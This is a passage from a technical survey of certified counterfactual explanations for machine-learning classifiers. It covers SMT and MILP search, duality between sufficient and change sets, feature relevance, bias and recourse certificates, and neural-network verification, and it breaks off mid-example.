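Deletion treats raising an income by €100 the same as raising it by €100,000. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) presents MACE, a method that instead searches for the nearest counterfactual. MACE measures a change in a numerical feature as a fraction of that feature's range and counts any change in a categorical feature as 1. The distance can then be the share of features changed, the average change, the largest change, or a combination of these.

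MACE translates the model and the distance into logic and asks an SMT solver whether a permitted input with another class exists within distance $\delta$:

$$\exists x \in P:\quad f(x) \neq f(v) \;\wedge\; d(x, v) \leq \delta.$$

Here $P$ is the set of permitted inputs, which can exclude a lower age or a changed sex. MACE lowers $\delta$ if the solver finds an input and raises it if the solver proves there is none. Each call halves the interval that contains the minimum distance, so about ten calls locate that distance to within a thousandth of the scale.

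The applicant at (0,0,0) again cannot change $x_3$, and distance is the share of features changed. With $\delta = 1/2$ she may change at most one feature, and the solver proves that neither permitted change, to (1,0,0) or (0,1,0), works. With $\delta = 3/4$ it finds (1,1,0) at distance 2/3. Distances in this model are multiples of 1/3, so 2/3 is the exact minimum. The heuristic search stopped at the same two one-feature changes and gave no information about other inputs, whereas the exact search rules out every permitted input up to distance 1/2 and then continues to larger distances.

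Karimi and colleagues call the proven lower bound a certificate that no closer counterfactual exists, because a solver constructs a proof when it returns "unsatisfiable". A user who never sees that proof still has to trust the solver. The certificate depends on the choice of $d$ and $P$, and rescaling a single feature can change which input is nearest. If the solver finds nothing even at the largest distance, no permitted change produces a counterfactual. The next section covers this case.

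Speed is the main difficulty. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, report that the SMT solver behind MACE might never finish on a network with 20 neurons. They use MILP for networks built from ReLU units, which output $\hat z = \max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. If $z$ is known to lie between $l \leq 0$ and $u \geq 0$, a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1 captures the unit exactly:

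$$\hat z \geq 0, \qquad \hat z \geq z, \qquad \hat z \leq u\,a, \qquad \hat z \leq z - l\,(1-a).$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $\hat z = z$, and $a = 0$ forces $\hat z = 0$. The solver may have to try both values for every unit, which can take time exponential in the number of units. But if the bounds show that $z$ is always positive or always negative, the value of $a$ is known before the search begins.

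The search begins with a very small distance, since a narrow range of inputs gives tight bounds throughout the network, and increases the distance exponentially until it finds a counterfactual. A binary search then finds the nearest one. Simple interval arithmetic gives bounds that loosen quickly with depth, because it considers each neuron's worst case separately, even when those cases can't occur together. Mohammadi and colleagues compute tighter bounds by solving two linear optimization problems per hidden neuron. On three tabular datasets about income, credit and criminal recidivism, they report finding a counterfactual for every person, with run times comparable to gradient-based methods.

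### Conjunctive counterfactuals

The nearest counterfactual is still a single input, with no guarantee for its neighbours. Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) call the guaranteed kind of answer described earlier a "conjunctive counterfactual explanation". It consists of a minimal set of changed features, a witness that supplies their new values, and a support, which is the set of other features that must stay as they are. The remaining features can take any value.

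The algorithm makes two deletion passes. The first finds a minimal change set and its witness, as above. The second starts from the witness with all features fixed and tries to free them one by one, asking each time whether every input that agrees with the witness on the remaining fixed features still has the new class. For the change set {2} and the witness (1,1,0):

| Feature tested | Inputs to cover | Outputs | Result |
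|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,1,0), (1,1,0) | 0, 1 | feature 1 stays fixed |
| 3 | (1,1,0), (1,1,1) | 1, 1 | feature 3 is free |

The support is {1}. For the change set {3} and the witness (1,0,1), the same pass frees features 1 and 2, leaving the support empty. These are the two guarantees given earlier for the small model.

The second pass can skip the changed features. If the guarantee held without fixing one of them, that feature could go back to its original value without affecting the new class. A smaller change would then have been enough, but the first pass had already ruled that out.

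The support can include a feature that was irrelevant to the original prediction, as feature 1 was here. Suppose an applicant learns from the explanation of her refusal that $x_1$ played no part in it. If she lets $x_1$ lapse while she works on $x_2$, she will be refused again.

Another kind of guarantee comes from an older philosophical account by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, in which "if A had been the case, B would have been" is true when B holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds. For a classifier, this means listing every differently classified input that differs from the original in as few features as possible. In the small model these are (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), and the explanation is "if $x_2$ or $x_3$ had been 1, the output would have been 1." The list can become very long, and with continuous features it can be infinite.

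### Run times and results on 21 datasets

The experiment by Ignatiev and colleagues on 3,755 tree predictions also covered ReLU networks on the same inputs. The datasets had 7 to 60 features and supplied at most 200 inputs each. For each dataset, the researchers trained a boosted tree ensemble with 50 trees per class and a network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons. The networks had 273 to 1,121 parameters. The researchers used a MaxSAT solver for the trees and a MILP solver for the networks, on a laptop with a limit of five minutes per explanation.

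The researchers ran the three heuristic methods on the same predictions and checked every returned point against the model:

| Model | Method | Successful searches | Features changed (mean) | Seconds (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Conjunctive | 3,755 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Trees | DiCE | 3,754 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Trees | Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Trees | Wachter | 3,461 | 20.6 | 41.1 |
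| Networks | Conjunctive | 3,755 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Networks | DiCE | 3,755 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Networks | Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.8 | 27.6 |
| Networks | Wachter | 3,357 | 20.1 | 4.2 |

The mean numbers of changed features include only successful searches. The Wachter method looks poor here partly because it minimises the total size of the change, which it can spread over many features. The slowest conjunctive explanation of a network took 28 seconds. Enumerating all closest counterexamples was much harder and hit the five-minute limit for 428 of the 3,755 tree predictions. The completed lists had a median of 19 entries and a maximum of 17,697.

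One dataset shows how little a failed search means. On "threeOf9", which has nine yes-or-no features, the Wachter method succeeded for only 9 of the 200 tree predictions, although the exact method found that changing a single feature was enough. (The researchers also rejected points outside the observed range of values, so some of the failures may be of that kind.)

DiCE does well in the table. On the networks, it changed fewer features than the exact method in about a fifth of cases. On "promoters", a dataset of DNA sequences, it changed 4.2 features on average, while the exact method changed 6.1. The exact method's sets there were minimal but not always the smallest.

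One could also take a point from DiCE and run only the second pass on it, without requiring the changed features to stay fixed. Ignatiev and colleagues tried this and got guaranteed regions of about the same size. But for 22.6% of DiCE's points on the trees, the sufficient set left out at least one feature that DiCE had changed. This can't happen when the change is minimal, for the same reason that the second pass can skip the changed features. So in at least those cases, DiCE recommended a change that the applicant didn't need to make.

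The guarantees were much wider for trees than for networks. On average, 58.3% of the features were free for trees and 17.4% for networks. Of the network explanations, 21.8% had no free features, so they covered only the witness. Many witnesses lay almost on the decision boundary, where features have little room to vary. Moving the witness further into its class, without changing any other features, raised the free share to 22.2% and cut the share of explanations that covered a single point to 11.8%. The average for trees includes features that the model never uses, which are free by default and don't make the guarantee more informative. For example, the trees for "promoters" use one feature out of 58, so 98.3% of the features are free. Among the features that the trees use, 48.9% were free on average.

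All these models are small. The number of reasoner calls grows linearly with the number of features, but the time for each call can grow exponentially with the size of the model. The experiment therefore supports exact search for ordinary tabular models, but its results can't be extended to a network with a million parameters.

### Five kinds of counterfactual

A prediction can have many counter-explanations, and someone has to choose which of them to show. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) names two common criteria: proximity, meaning a small change overall, and sparsity, meaning few changed features. Amgoud and Cooper ask a prior question, namely what a counterfactual should state. They set out nine axioms, prove which combinations are possible, and arrive at five kinds. The small model has all of them for (1,0,0):

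| Kind | Condition | Minimal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | every input that lacks any of these values has another class | $x_3 = 0$ |
| Sceptical necessary reason | replacing exactly these present values, by any others, changes the class | $x_2 = 0$; $x_3 = 0$ |
| Global sufficient reason | every input with these values has another class | $x_3 = 1$; $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 = 1$ |
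| Sceptical sufficient reason | the same, using only values that the instance lacks | $x_3 = 1$ |
| Credulous sufficient reason | switching to these values changes the class if the rest stays as it is | $x_2 = 1$; $x_3 = 1$ |

Nearly all existing methods, including DiCE and the nearest-counterfactual searches, produce credulous sufficient reasons.

One of the impossibility theorems shows why a guarantee may need a support. No method can always give an answer, mention only new values, and guarantee another class for every input that has those values. For example, if a model outputs 1 only when exactly one of two binary features is 1, no answer for the instance (0,0) can meet the last two conditions. The answer "$x_1 = 1$" fails at (1,1), and so does "$x_2 = 1$". Setting both to 1 gives (1,1), where the output is still 0. Credulous reasons give up the guarantee, while conjunctive counterfactuals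 keep it by also mentioning a value that doesn't change. Here, the answer would be to set $x_1$ to 1 and keep $x_2$ at 0.

Amgoud and Cooper favour necessary reasons where they exist. "It was the temperature" is shorter than a list of all the temperatures that would have made a difference, and psychologists have found that people like short explanations. The paper doesn't test the five kinds on users, so the case for necessary reasons rests on general findings about explanations. Sometimes no necessary reason exists, as when a model recommends the cinema on a freezing day for a friend who likes reading. If she liked skiing, the model would recommend the mountains, but if she liked climbing, it would still recommend the cinema. Her taste alone is therefore not a necessary reason, and neither is the temperature or the two together. With yes-or-no features, the choice of kind hardly matters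 for a single prediction, because naming the value to give up also determines the new one.

### Counterfactuals without support in the data

None of these axioms requires the new input to resemble the training data, so a search can end in a region where no training examples support the model's output. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the counterfactual's class without crossing a decision boundary. If a pocket of "approve" surrounded by refusals contains no correctly approved applicant from the training data, the counterfactuals in it are unjustified.

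To estimate how common such pockets are, the researchers sampled points around each test instance, out to the nearest correctly classified training example of the other class. They linked nearby sampled points of the same class into clusters and checked whether each cluster reached a training example. On four small datasets, between 29% and 81% of instances had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The pockets were often tiny. On the iris dataset, 41% of instances had at least one, but only 0.05% of the sampled counterfactuals lay in them. On a criminal recidivism dataset, that share was 26.6%.

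Laugel and colleagues then ran three search methods on the instances where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the results were justified, depending on the method and the dataset. Growing Spheres, which looks for the closest point, did slightly worse than methods that accept a longer distance in exchange for a more confident prediction or fewer changed features. An exact search for the nearest counterfactual may therefore return unjustified results more often than an approximate one, since it will find even the smallest pocket if that pocket is closest.

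Because the test relies on sampling, it can miss a narrow passage that connects a cluster to the data, or link separate regions when the points are too far apart. The percentages are also only estimates for low-dimensional data. They are still high enough that a user should ask whether a witness resembles any real case, because a proof that the model would approve an input gives no reason to think the approval makes sense.

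### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

The same search can produce an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. Mohammadi and colleagues take their bounds from research on such attacks and describe the two problems as formally similar but different in meaning and practice. Karimi and colleagues say the two differ in purpose, since an attacker wants a change that people won't notice, while an applicant needs one she can understand and carry out.

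Regardless of anyone's purpose, an adversarial example has to be an error, while a counterfactual does not. A loan classifier that was right about every input would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, because some applicants deserve a loan and others narrowly miss one. Suppose that output 1 in the small model means approval and $x_2$ records whether the applicant has a steady job. The witness (1,1,0) may then be sound advice. If $x_2$ instead records whether she has a landline, and landlines have no bearing on repayment, the approval is a mistake and the same witness shows how to exploit it. No reasoner can distinguish these cases, because the constraints describe only what the model outputs, not what it should output.

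Unnecessary changes also matter more in a counterfactual than in an adversarial example. An attacker loses nothing by altering five features when two would be enough, as long as nobody notices. But an applicant who sees five changes will assume that she needs all five. If one of them is her sex, she may conclude that the bank discriminates, even though the model's output doesn't depend on sex.

Checking a witness against the training data does not reliably filter out adversarial examples either. Laugel and colleagues mention unfinished experiments in which adversarial examples seemed to meet their definition of justified, so a path may connect a witness to real data even when the model misclassifies the witness.

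## How to certify that a feature or a change cannot explain the outcome

An exact search for a counterfactual sometimes ends with a proof that none exists. This proof is useful to the applicant because it rules out every change the search allowed. Similar proofs can show that one suspected feature, such as a postcode, cannot explain the outcome, or that an applicant has no way to reverse a refusal. They use a theorem about how sufficient sets and change sets overlap.

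### The duality theorem

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a hitting set. According to the duality theorem, the minimal sufficient sets for a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its minimal change sets, and vice versa. Létoffé and colleagues trace the result to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

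For an instance $v$ and the full feature set $N$, the proof takes four steps:

1. Every sufficient set $S$ meets every change set $C$. A witness for $C$ differs from $v$ only on $C$. If $S$ and $C$ had no member in common, the witness would agree with $v$ on all of $S$ and would have to get the same output, but a witness gets a different one.
2. Any set $H$ that meets every minimal change set is sufficient. Otherwise $N \setminus H$ would be a change set, and some minimal change set inside it would have no member in $H$.
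3. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the minimal change sets, so the minimal ones are the same too.
4. Any set $K$ that meets every minimal sufficient set is a change set. Otherwise $N \setminus K$ would be sufficient, and some minimal sufficient set inside it would have no member in $K$. Together with step 1, this proves the reverse direction.

In the small model, the instance (1,0,0) has the minimal change sets {2} and {3}. A set that meets both must contain 2 and 3, so {2,3} is the only minimal sufficient set. The instance (1,1,1), with output 1, has the minimal change sets {1,3}, with witness (0,1,0), and {2,3}, with witness (1,0,0). A set meets both if it contains 3, or if it contains 1 and 2, so the minimal sufficient sets are {3} and {1,2}.

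The theorem also recovers the sufficient set missing from the example about reading habits. In that example, the prediction "reads" changes if the item becomes long, or if the thread becomes old and the author unknown. The minimal change sets are therefore {length} and {thread, author}. Their minimal hitting sets are {length, thread} and the missing one, {length, author}.

The proof needs an exact test of sufficiency. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes a cautious test for neural additive models, which sum the outputs of small networks that each take only some of the features as input. The test chooses values for the free features separately for each network, even when no single input could contain all those values at once. Any set that passes is sufficient, but a sufficient set can fail because of an impossible combination of values, so when a set fails, the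 remaining features need not be a change set.

One sufficient set is enough to rule out a particular change, because the output stays the same under any change that doesn't alter the features in the set. In the experiment by Ignatiev and colleagues on 3,755 predictions, a minimal sufficient set for a tree ensemble had 9.0 features on average and took 1.5 seconds to find. The datasets averaged 27 features, so one set typically ruled out any combination of changes to roughly two thirds of them, including some that the trees never use. For the neural networks, the sets averaged 19.7 features, so they ruled out changes to far fewer features.

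### Conditions for a whole class

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proves a version of the theorem that doesn't start from an instance. An explanation of a class is a minimal list of conditions that guarantees the class for every input that meets them. A counterexample, in the paper's sense, is a minimal list of conditions that guarantees some other class, so it describes a whole family of inputs, unlike the single inputs that refute a rule.

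Their example is a textbook dataset about whether a customer will wait for a restaurant table. A small set of rules predicts "wait" under either of two explanations, and three counterexamples guarantee "don't wait". Each explanation conflicts with each counterexample on at least one feature:

| Counterexample | Conflict with "some patrons, wait of at most 60 minutes" | Conflict with "weekend, not the top price, wait of at most 60 minutes" |
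|---|---|---|
| Not a weekend, and patrons not "some" | patrons | weekend |
| Wait of over 60 minutes | waiting time | waiting time |
| Patrons not "some", and top price | patrons | price |

The paper calls such a conflict "breaking". It must occur because the model gives each input only one class. If an explanation and a counterexample didn't conflict, one customer could match both, and the model would have to predict both "wait" and "don't wait" for them.

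The small model has two explanations of output 1, namely "$x_3 = 1$" and "$x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$". The counterexamples are "$x_1 = 0$ and $x_3 = 0$" and "$x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 0$", and each conflicts with both explanations.

A complete class-level list also gives the nearest counterfactual for any instance. For an instance with output 0, we take each explanation of output 1, fill in the unmentioned features from the instance, and keep the closest result. For (1,0,0), this gives (1,0,1) and (1,1,0), which each differ from the instance in one feature. The list has to be complete because a missing explanation might have given a closer result.

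### Listing every minimal set

The 2019 paper also gives an algorithm that builds up explanations and counterexamples together. The same method works for a single prediction. In each round, the program computes a smallest hitting set of the change sets it has found so far and asks the reasoner whether that set is sufficient. If it is, the program saves it and never proposes it or a superset of it again. If it isn't, the reasoner returns an input with another output, and the program reduces the differences between that input and the instance to a new minimal change set. For (1,1,1), a run might go like this:

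| Round | Change sets found so far | Proposed hitting set | Reasoner's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | the empty set | not sufficient: (1,0,0) | change set {2,3} |
| 2 | {2,3} | {2} | not sufficient: (0,1,0) | change set {1,3} |
| 3 | {2,3}, {1,3} | {3} | sufficient | save {3} |
| 4 | {2,3}, {1,3} | {1,2} | sufficient | save {1,2} |
| 5 | {2,3}, {1,3} | none left | | stop |

At the end, the saved sets include every minimal sufficient set, because every such set is a hitting set and the program has run out of new hitting sets. The list of change sets is also complete, because different collections of minimal sets have different minimal hitting sets. At the class level, the algorithm finds every explanation but may stop before it has found every counterexample.

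A complete list of either the minimal sufficient sets or the minimal change sets shows which features matter at all. Each minimal set of one kind is a minimal hitting set for the sets of the other kind. Every feature in a minimal hitting set must be its only member that belongs to some set it hits, because otherwise the feature could be removed. So every feature in a minimal sufficient set also appears in some minimal change set, and vice versa, which means that a feature absent from one complete list is also absent from the other. Létoffé and colleagues note that a program can use either list to find the features that matter in linear time.

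A decision tree never has more minimal change sets than leaves. Each leaf with another class yields one candidate, the set of features whose values keep the instance from reaching that leaf. Discarding every candidate that contains a smaller one leaves all the minimal change sets. A smallest sufficient set is hard to find even for a tree because it is a smallest hitting set of those candidates, and finding smallest hitting sets is NP-hard.

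For other models, the lists can be too long. If a model with 31 yes-or-no features outputs 1 whenever at least 16 of them are 1, the instance with all features at 1 has 300,540,195 minimal sufficient sets, one for every choice of 16 features. Each round also involves solving NP-hard problems, both in the reasoner and in finding the hitting set. Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may have to list exponentially many explanations and counterexamples, though they say this often doesn't happen in practice.

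In a small test of their own, the researchers trained neural networks to tell a handwritten 5 from a 6, with each pixel reduced to black or white. They let only a chosen patch vary, of 20 pixels for the 5 and seven for the 6. With the rest of the image fixed, keeping any one pixel in the patch unchanged was enough to preserve the prediction. By duality, any change that flips the prediction must therefore alter every pixel in the patch, and the program found exactly one such counterexample for each image. The result illustrates the theorem, but the researchers had picked the patches for their likely importance, and the test didn't cover changes to the rest of the image.

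### Necessary and irrelevant features

Most users want to ask about one feature, and answering them by listing every minimal sufficient set takes a lot of computation. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) studies how to determine whether a feature is necessary, meaning it occurs in every minimal sufficient set, or irrelevant, meaning it occurs in none.

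Checking whether a feature $t$ is necessary takes one reasoner call, because $t$ is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the output. If it can, $\{t\}$ is a change set, so every sufficient set must contain $t$. If it can't, the other features together are sufficient, and they contain a minimal sufficient set without $t$. When $t$ has only a few possible values, running the model once for each value is enough, and no reasoner is needed. In the small model, features 2 and 3 are necessary at (1,0,0), and no feature is necessary at (1,1,1).

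Saying that a feature is irrelevant is a stronger claim than saying that changing it alone has no effect. At (1,1,1), changing feature 1 alone does not change the outcome, but feature 1 belongs to the minimal sufficient set {1,2} and to the minimal change set {1,3}. A single set that is sufficient with feature $t$ and insufficient without it proves that $t$ is relevant, because every minimal sufficient set inside it must contain $t$. Proving that $t$ is irrelevant requires ruling out all such sets, and with $n$ features there are $2^{n-1}$ candidates that contain $t$.

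Huang and colleagues give an algorithm for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the output. A SAT solver generates a set of features that contains $t$. The program holds those features at their present values and runs the model twice, first with all other features at their lowest values and then with them at their highest. If the two outputs agree, monotonicity guarantees the same output for everything in between, so the set is sufficient. The program then frees $t$ as well and repeats the test. If the outputs now differ, $t$ is relevant. Otherwise the program adds a constraint to the solver, which usually blocks many candidate sets.

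The small model is monotonic. Here is the algorithm for feature 1 at (1,0,0):

| Proposed set | Lowest input and output | Highest input and output | New constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | (1,0,0): 0 | (1,1,1): 1 | include 2 or 3 |
| {1,2} | (1,0,0): 0 | (1,0,1): 1 | include 3 |
| {1,3} | (1,0,0): 0 | (1,1,0): 1 | include 2 |
| {1,2,3} | (1,0,0): 0 | (1,0,0): 0 | leave out 2 or 3, because {2,3} is also sufficient |

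No set can meet all four constraints, so feature 1 is irrelevant to this prediction, although its SHAP score is 1/12.

The paper's worked example contains a slip. The model has four features and outputs 1 if at least two of the first three are 1, and the question is whether feature 4 is relevant when all four are 1. The fifth proposal, {2,3,4}, is sufficient, but the printed trace lists it as insufficient and then stops. With the right constraint, the solver proposes two more sets before it runs out, but the conclusion that feature 4 is irrelevant doesn't change.

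Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on deep lattice networks, a type of monotonic neural network, trained on five datasets. For each of 200 instances per dataset, they asked whether one random feature was relevant. Of the 1,000 features, 480 were irrelevant. The average time per question ranged from 1.4 to 8.3 seconds, depending on the dataset, and the slowest answer took 40 seconds. Running the networks took up almost all of the time.

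The experiments used a different method for sentential decision diagrams, which are Boolean circuits whose structure makes sufficiency easy to check. The circuits had between 183 and 513 features. Only 81 of 1,100 features were irrelevant, and average times stayed below 23 seconds, though one question took almost 16 minutes. Irrelevance is therefore practical to certify for some fairly large models, but these are models for which checking sufficiency takes little computation. The experiments didn't include boosted trees or ordinary neural networks.

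### Complexity by type of model

The theory explains that choice. Huang and colleagues combine earlier results with their own, which give the following picture:

| Model | Is the feature necessary? | Is the feature relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Naive Bayes classifier | polynomial time | in NP |
| Monotonic classifier, d-DNNF circuit | polynomial time | NP-complete |
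| Decision list or set, random forest, boosted trees, neural network | one reasoner call | in $\Sigma_2^P$ |
| DNF formula (an OR of ANDs) | one reasoner call | $\Sigma_2^P$-hard |

A d-DNNF circuit is a Boolean circuit restricted in ways that make many questions about it easy to answer. Sentential decision diagrams are one kind of d-DNNF circuit. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ contains questions of the form "is there a set such that, for all inputs, ...?" The hardest of these are probably hard even for a program that can get instant answers to NP questions, because it would still have to search through the sets.

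*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) examines how hard it is to find these sets. For a single decision tree, finding even a smallest change set takes polynomial time. For a majority vote of many trees, finding even a minimal set of either kind is intractable in general, however small the individual trees are. It becomes manageable when both the number of trees and their sizes are small.

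Decision lists and decision sets, which consist of plain if-then rules, are harder to analyze than trees. Finding a minimal change set is intractable even for a single list or set whose rules are all short. Ordyniak and colleagues connect such results to the question of whether a model gives all inputs the same class. A change set exists only if the model gives some inputs different classes, so finding one also answers that question, which is hard when rules overlap. Even when people can read a model, it may therefore still be hard for them to exclude an explanation.

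For any model with yes-or-no features, we can find out whether changing at most $k$ features can change the output by flipping every set of up to $k$ features and running the model each time. With 50 features and $k = 3$, that takes 20,875 runs. If the output never changes, this certifies that no change to three or fewer features could have changed it. The method doesn't require seeing inside the model, but the number of runs grows quickly with $k$.

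*ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) proposes a query language for questions about yes-or-no models. Necessity and relevance are both fixed queries in this language, and a user can combine them with other queries. For models such as decision trees and d-DNNF circuits, a program can answer any given fixed query with the same number of SAT calls whatever the model's size, though each call may take longer on a larger model.

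Bassan and colleagues compare explanations of one prediction with global explanations, which cover all inputs. A global sufficient set without exceptions is sufficient at every input. The only minimal one contains every feature that ever affects the prediction. In the small model this set is {1,2,3}, so it excludes no features, even though feature 1 is irrelevant at (1,0,0).

If the definition tolerates some exceptions and averages over a fixed dataset, a program can find a minimal global set of features in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. It can remove features one at a time, because fixing another feature never lowers the global average. For a single prediction by a neural network or a tree ensemble, the corresponding problem is NP-hard, and no efficient algorithm can even get within a bounded factor of the smallest set unless P = NP. The global guarantee covers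 only an average over the dataset, so it does not exclude a feature as an explanation for one applicant's refusal.

### From features to permitted changes

A list of features describes permitted changes only crudely. An applicant may be able to move house but not grow younger, and she may have time for one change but not for two. Let $R(v)$ be the set of inputs that she could reach from $v$. To certify that no permitted change would alter the decision, a program must establish that

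$$\forall x \in R(v):\quad f(x) = f(v).$$

If an applicant can freely change only the features in some set $M$, no change she can make will alter the outcome exactly when the features outside $M$ are sufficient for it. In the small model, {2,3} certifies this for an applicant at (1,0,0) who can change only $x_1$.

Other restrictions can't be translated this way. The applicant at (0,0,0) who can't change $x_3$ can't reach output 1 if she has time for only one change, since (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) both have output 0. But {3} is not a sufficient set, because changing both $x_1$ and $x_2$ would give output 1. A certificate has to show that no reachable input has output 1, and here the feature sets alone don't identify which inputs are reachable.

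A certificate proves that no change in $R(v)$ alters the decision. This is reassuring if $R(v)$ contains the changes to a loan applicant's sex or ethnicity, but if $R(v)$ contains everything she could do to get the loan, it means that she can't get it.

### Protected attributes

Adnan Darwiche and Auguste Hirth (2020), in *On the Reasons Behind Decisions*, call a decision biased if a change to protected features alone could have changed it. By duality, a decision is unbiased in this sense exactly when some sufficient set avoids all the protected features. That is weaker than saying that no minimal sufficient set contains one. Suppose $x_1$ is the protected attribute in the small model:

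| Instance | Output | Minimal sufficient sets | Does some set avoid $x_1$? | Do all sets avoid $x_1$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | 0 | {2,3} | yes | yes |
| (1,1,1) | 1 | {3} and {1,2} | yes | no |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | {1,2} | no | no |

The decision on (1,1,0) is biased, because changing $x_1$ turns the output to 0. The decision on (1,1,1) is unbiased, because $x_3 = 1$ is enough for output 1 whatever $x_1$ is. An auditor who sees only the set {3} may wrongly conclude that the model ignores $x_1$, and one who sees only {1,2} may wrongly conclude that $x_1$ decided this case.

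The set {1,2} is still evidence of bias in the model as a whole. Darwiche and Hirth show that if a minimal sufficient set for any decision contains a protected feature, the model makes a biased decision on some input. Because the set is minimal, it is no longer sufficient without the protected feature, so some input agrees with the instance on the remaining features but gets a different output. Changing that input's protected feature to the instance's value makes it agree with the instance on the whole set, so it must then get the instance's output. The inputs before and after this change differ only in the protected feature, yet they get different outputs. For the instance (1,1,1) and the set {1,2}, these inputs are (0,1,0) and (1,1,0).

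The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a model can be biased even when one of its decisions is unbiased by the stricter standard. For example, no minimal sufficient set for (1,0,0) contains $x_1$, yet the model is biased at (1,1,0). Certifying that the whole model is unbiased would require showing that the attribute is absent from the global sufficient set that Bassan and colleagues describe.

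With several protected attributes, the test has to let all of them vary at once. If $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both protected, changing either one alone leaves the output at (1,1,1) unchanged, but changing both leads to (0,1,0) and output 0. Separate certificates for the two attributes would not detect this. Even a joint certificate covers only those attributes, so it doesn't rule out discrimination through a proxy such as a postcode.

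### Decisions that nobody can reverse

Recourse is a person's ability to change a decision about her through her own actions, and a prediction is "fixed" if no action available to her changes it. Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, test for fixed predictions by constructing the reachable set $R(v)$, the inputs that the person can reach under the stated rules. For discrete features, their program lists these inputs and runs the model on each. If any input gets the desired output, the person has recourse. If none does and the list is complete, the prediction is fixed. The test is inconclusive if the program has listed only part of the set and found no such input.

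This method needs only the model's outputs, and the same reachable sets can be reused for another model with the same features. However, the sets can become very large. Ten yes-or-no features that a person can change independently give 1,024 inputs, and each additional one doubles the number. The result also depends on the rules about what people can do. If the rules leave out an action that is available, the program may wrongly classify a prediction as fixed.

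Checking people one at a time can also miss those who are stuck, because the dataset may not contain them. Suppose only $x_1$ can change in the small model, and an audit covers the applicants at (0,1,0) and (1,0,1). The first can reach output 1 by moving to (1,1,0), and the second already has output 1, so the audit finds no problem. But the next applicant is at (0,0,0) and can't reach output 1.

*Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless et al., 2025) instead presents a method for finding whole regions in which everyone's prediction is fixed. In the example, the region is "$x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 0$", which includes (0,0,0) whether or not such a person appears in the data. For linear classifiers, the method finds these regions by solving an optimisation problem with whole-number variables and quadratic constraints. Each region also gives a readable description of the people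 the model shuts out, so a lender could find the problem before anyone applies.

Such answers can also matter legally. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract for about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula or algorithm would not be enough. The Court added that telling a person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result could be sufficiently transparent and intelligible.

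A minimal change set with its witness fits that description well. But the Court offered it as one possible form of explanation, and did not require the change to be minimal or within the person's power. It also did not require a proof when no change would have helped. A company that tells a customer "nothing you could have changed would have made a difference" is still making a claim about every input she could reach, and a failed heuristic search doesn't support that claim.

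## Certificates for neural networks

A neural network's inputs usually vary continuously, so no program can list every input a customer could reach. A verifier has to certify claims about those inputs instead. Most research on such certificates uses images, where the features are pixels and the question is which pixels must keep their current values for the class to stay the same.

### The verification query

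Suppose the network computes a score $f_k$ for each class $k$ and predicts the class with the highest score, which is $c$ for the instance $v$. To test whether a set $S$ is sufficient, a program holds the features in $S$ at their present values, lets every other feature move by at most $\varepsilon$, and asks whether class $c$ stays ahead of every other class:

$$\forall x:\quad x_S = v_S \;\wedge\; \max_{i \notin S} |x_i - v_i| \leq \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \min_{k \neq c}\,\bigl(f_c(x) - f_k(x)\bigr) > 0.$$

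This is the earlier definition of a sufficient set, with a small box around the instance as the domain. Here $\varepsilon$ is the radius, and the minimum on the right is the margin. The verifier proves the statement, returns an input that the network assigns to another class, or runs out of time.

Verification is NP-hard because ReLU units can compute logical operations. For inputs of 0 or 1, $\max(0, a+b-1)$ computes AND and $1-a$ computes NOT. The expression $a - \max(0, 2a-1)$ is 0 when $a$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so a network can also penalise in-between values. These expressions can be combined into a network that changes class exactly when its inputs satisfy a chosen logical formula. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every SAT problem quickly.

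### Bound propagation with two neurons

Verifiers avoid much of this work by computing bounds. Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad \text{margin} = 2.5 - h_1 - h_2.$$

The network predicts class A when the margin is positive. The instance is (0,0), with margin 2.5, and the radius is 1. Can the class change if both inputs vary?

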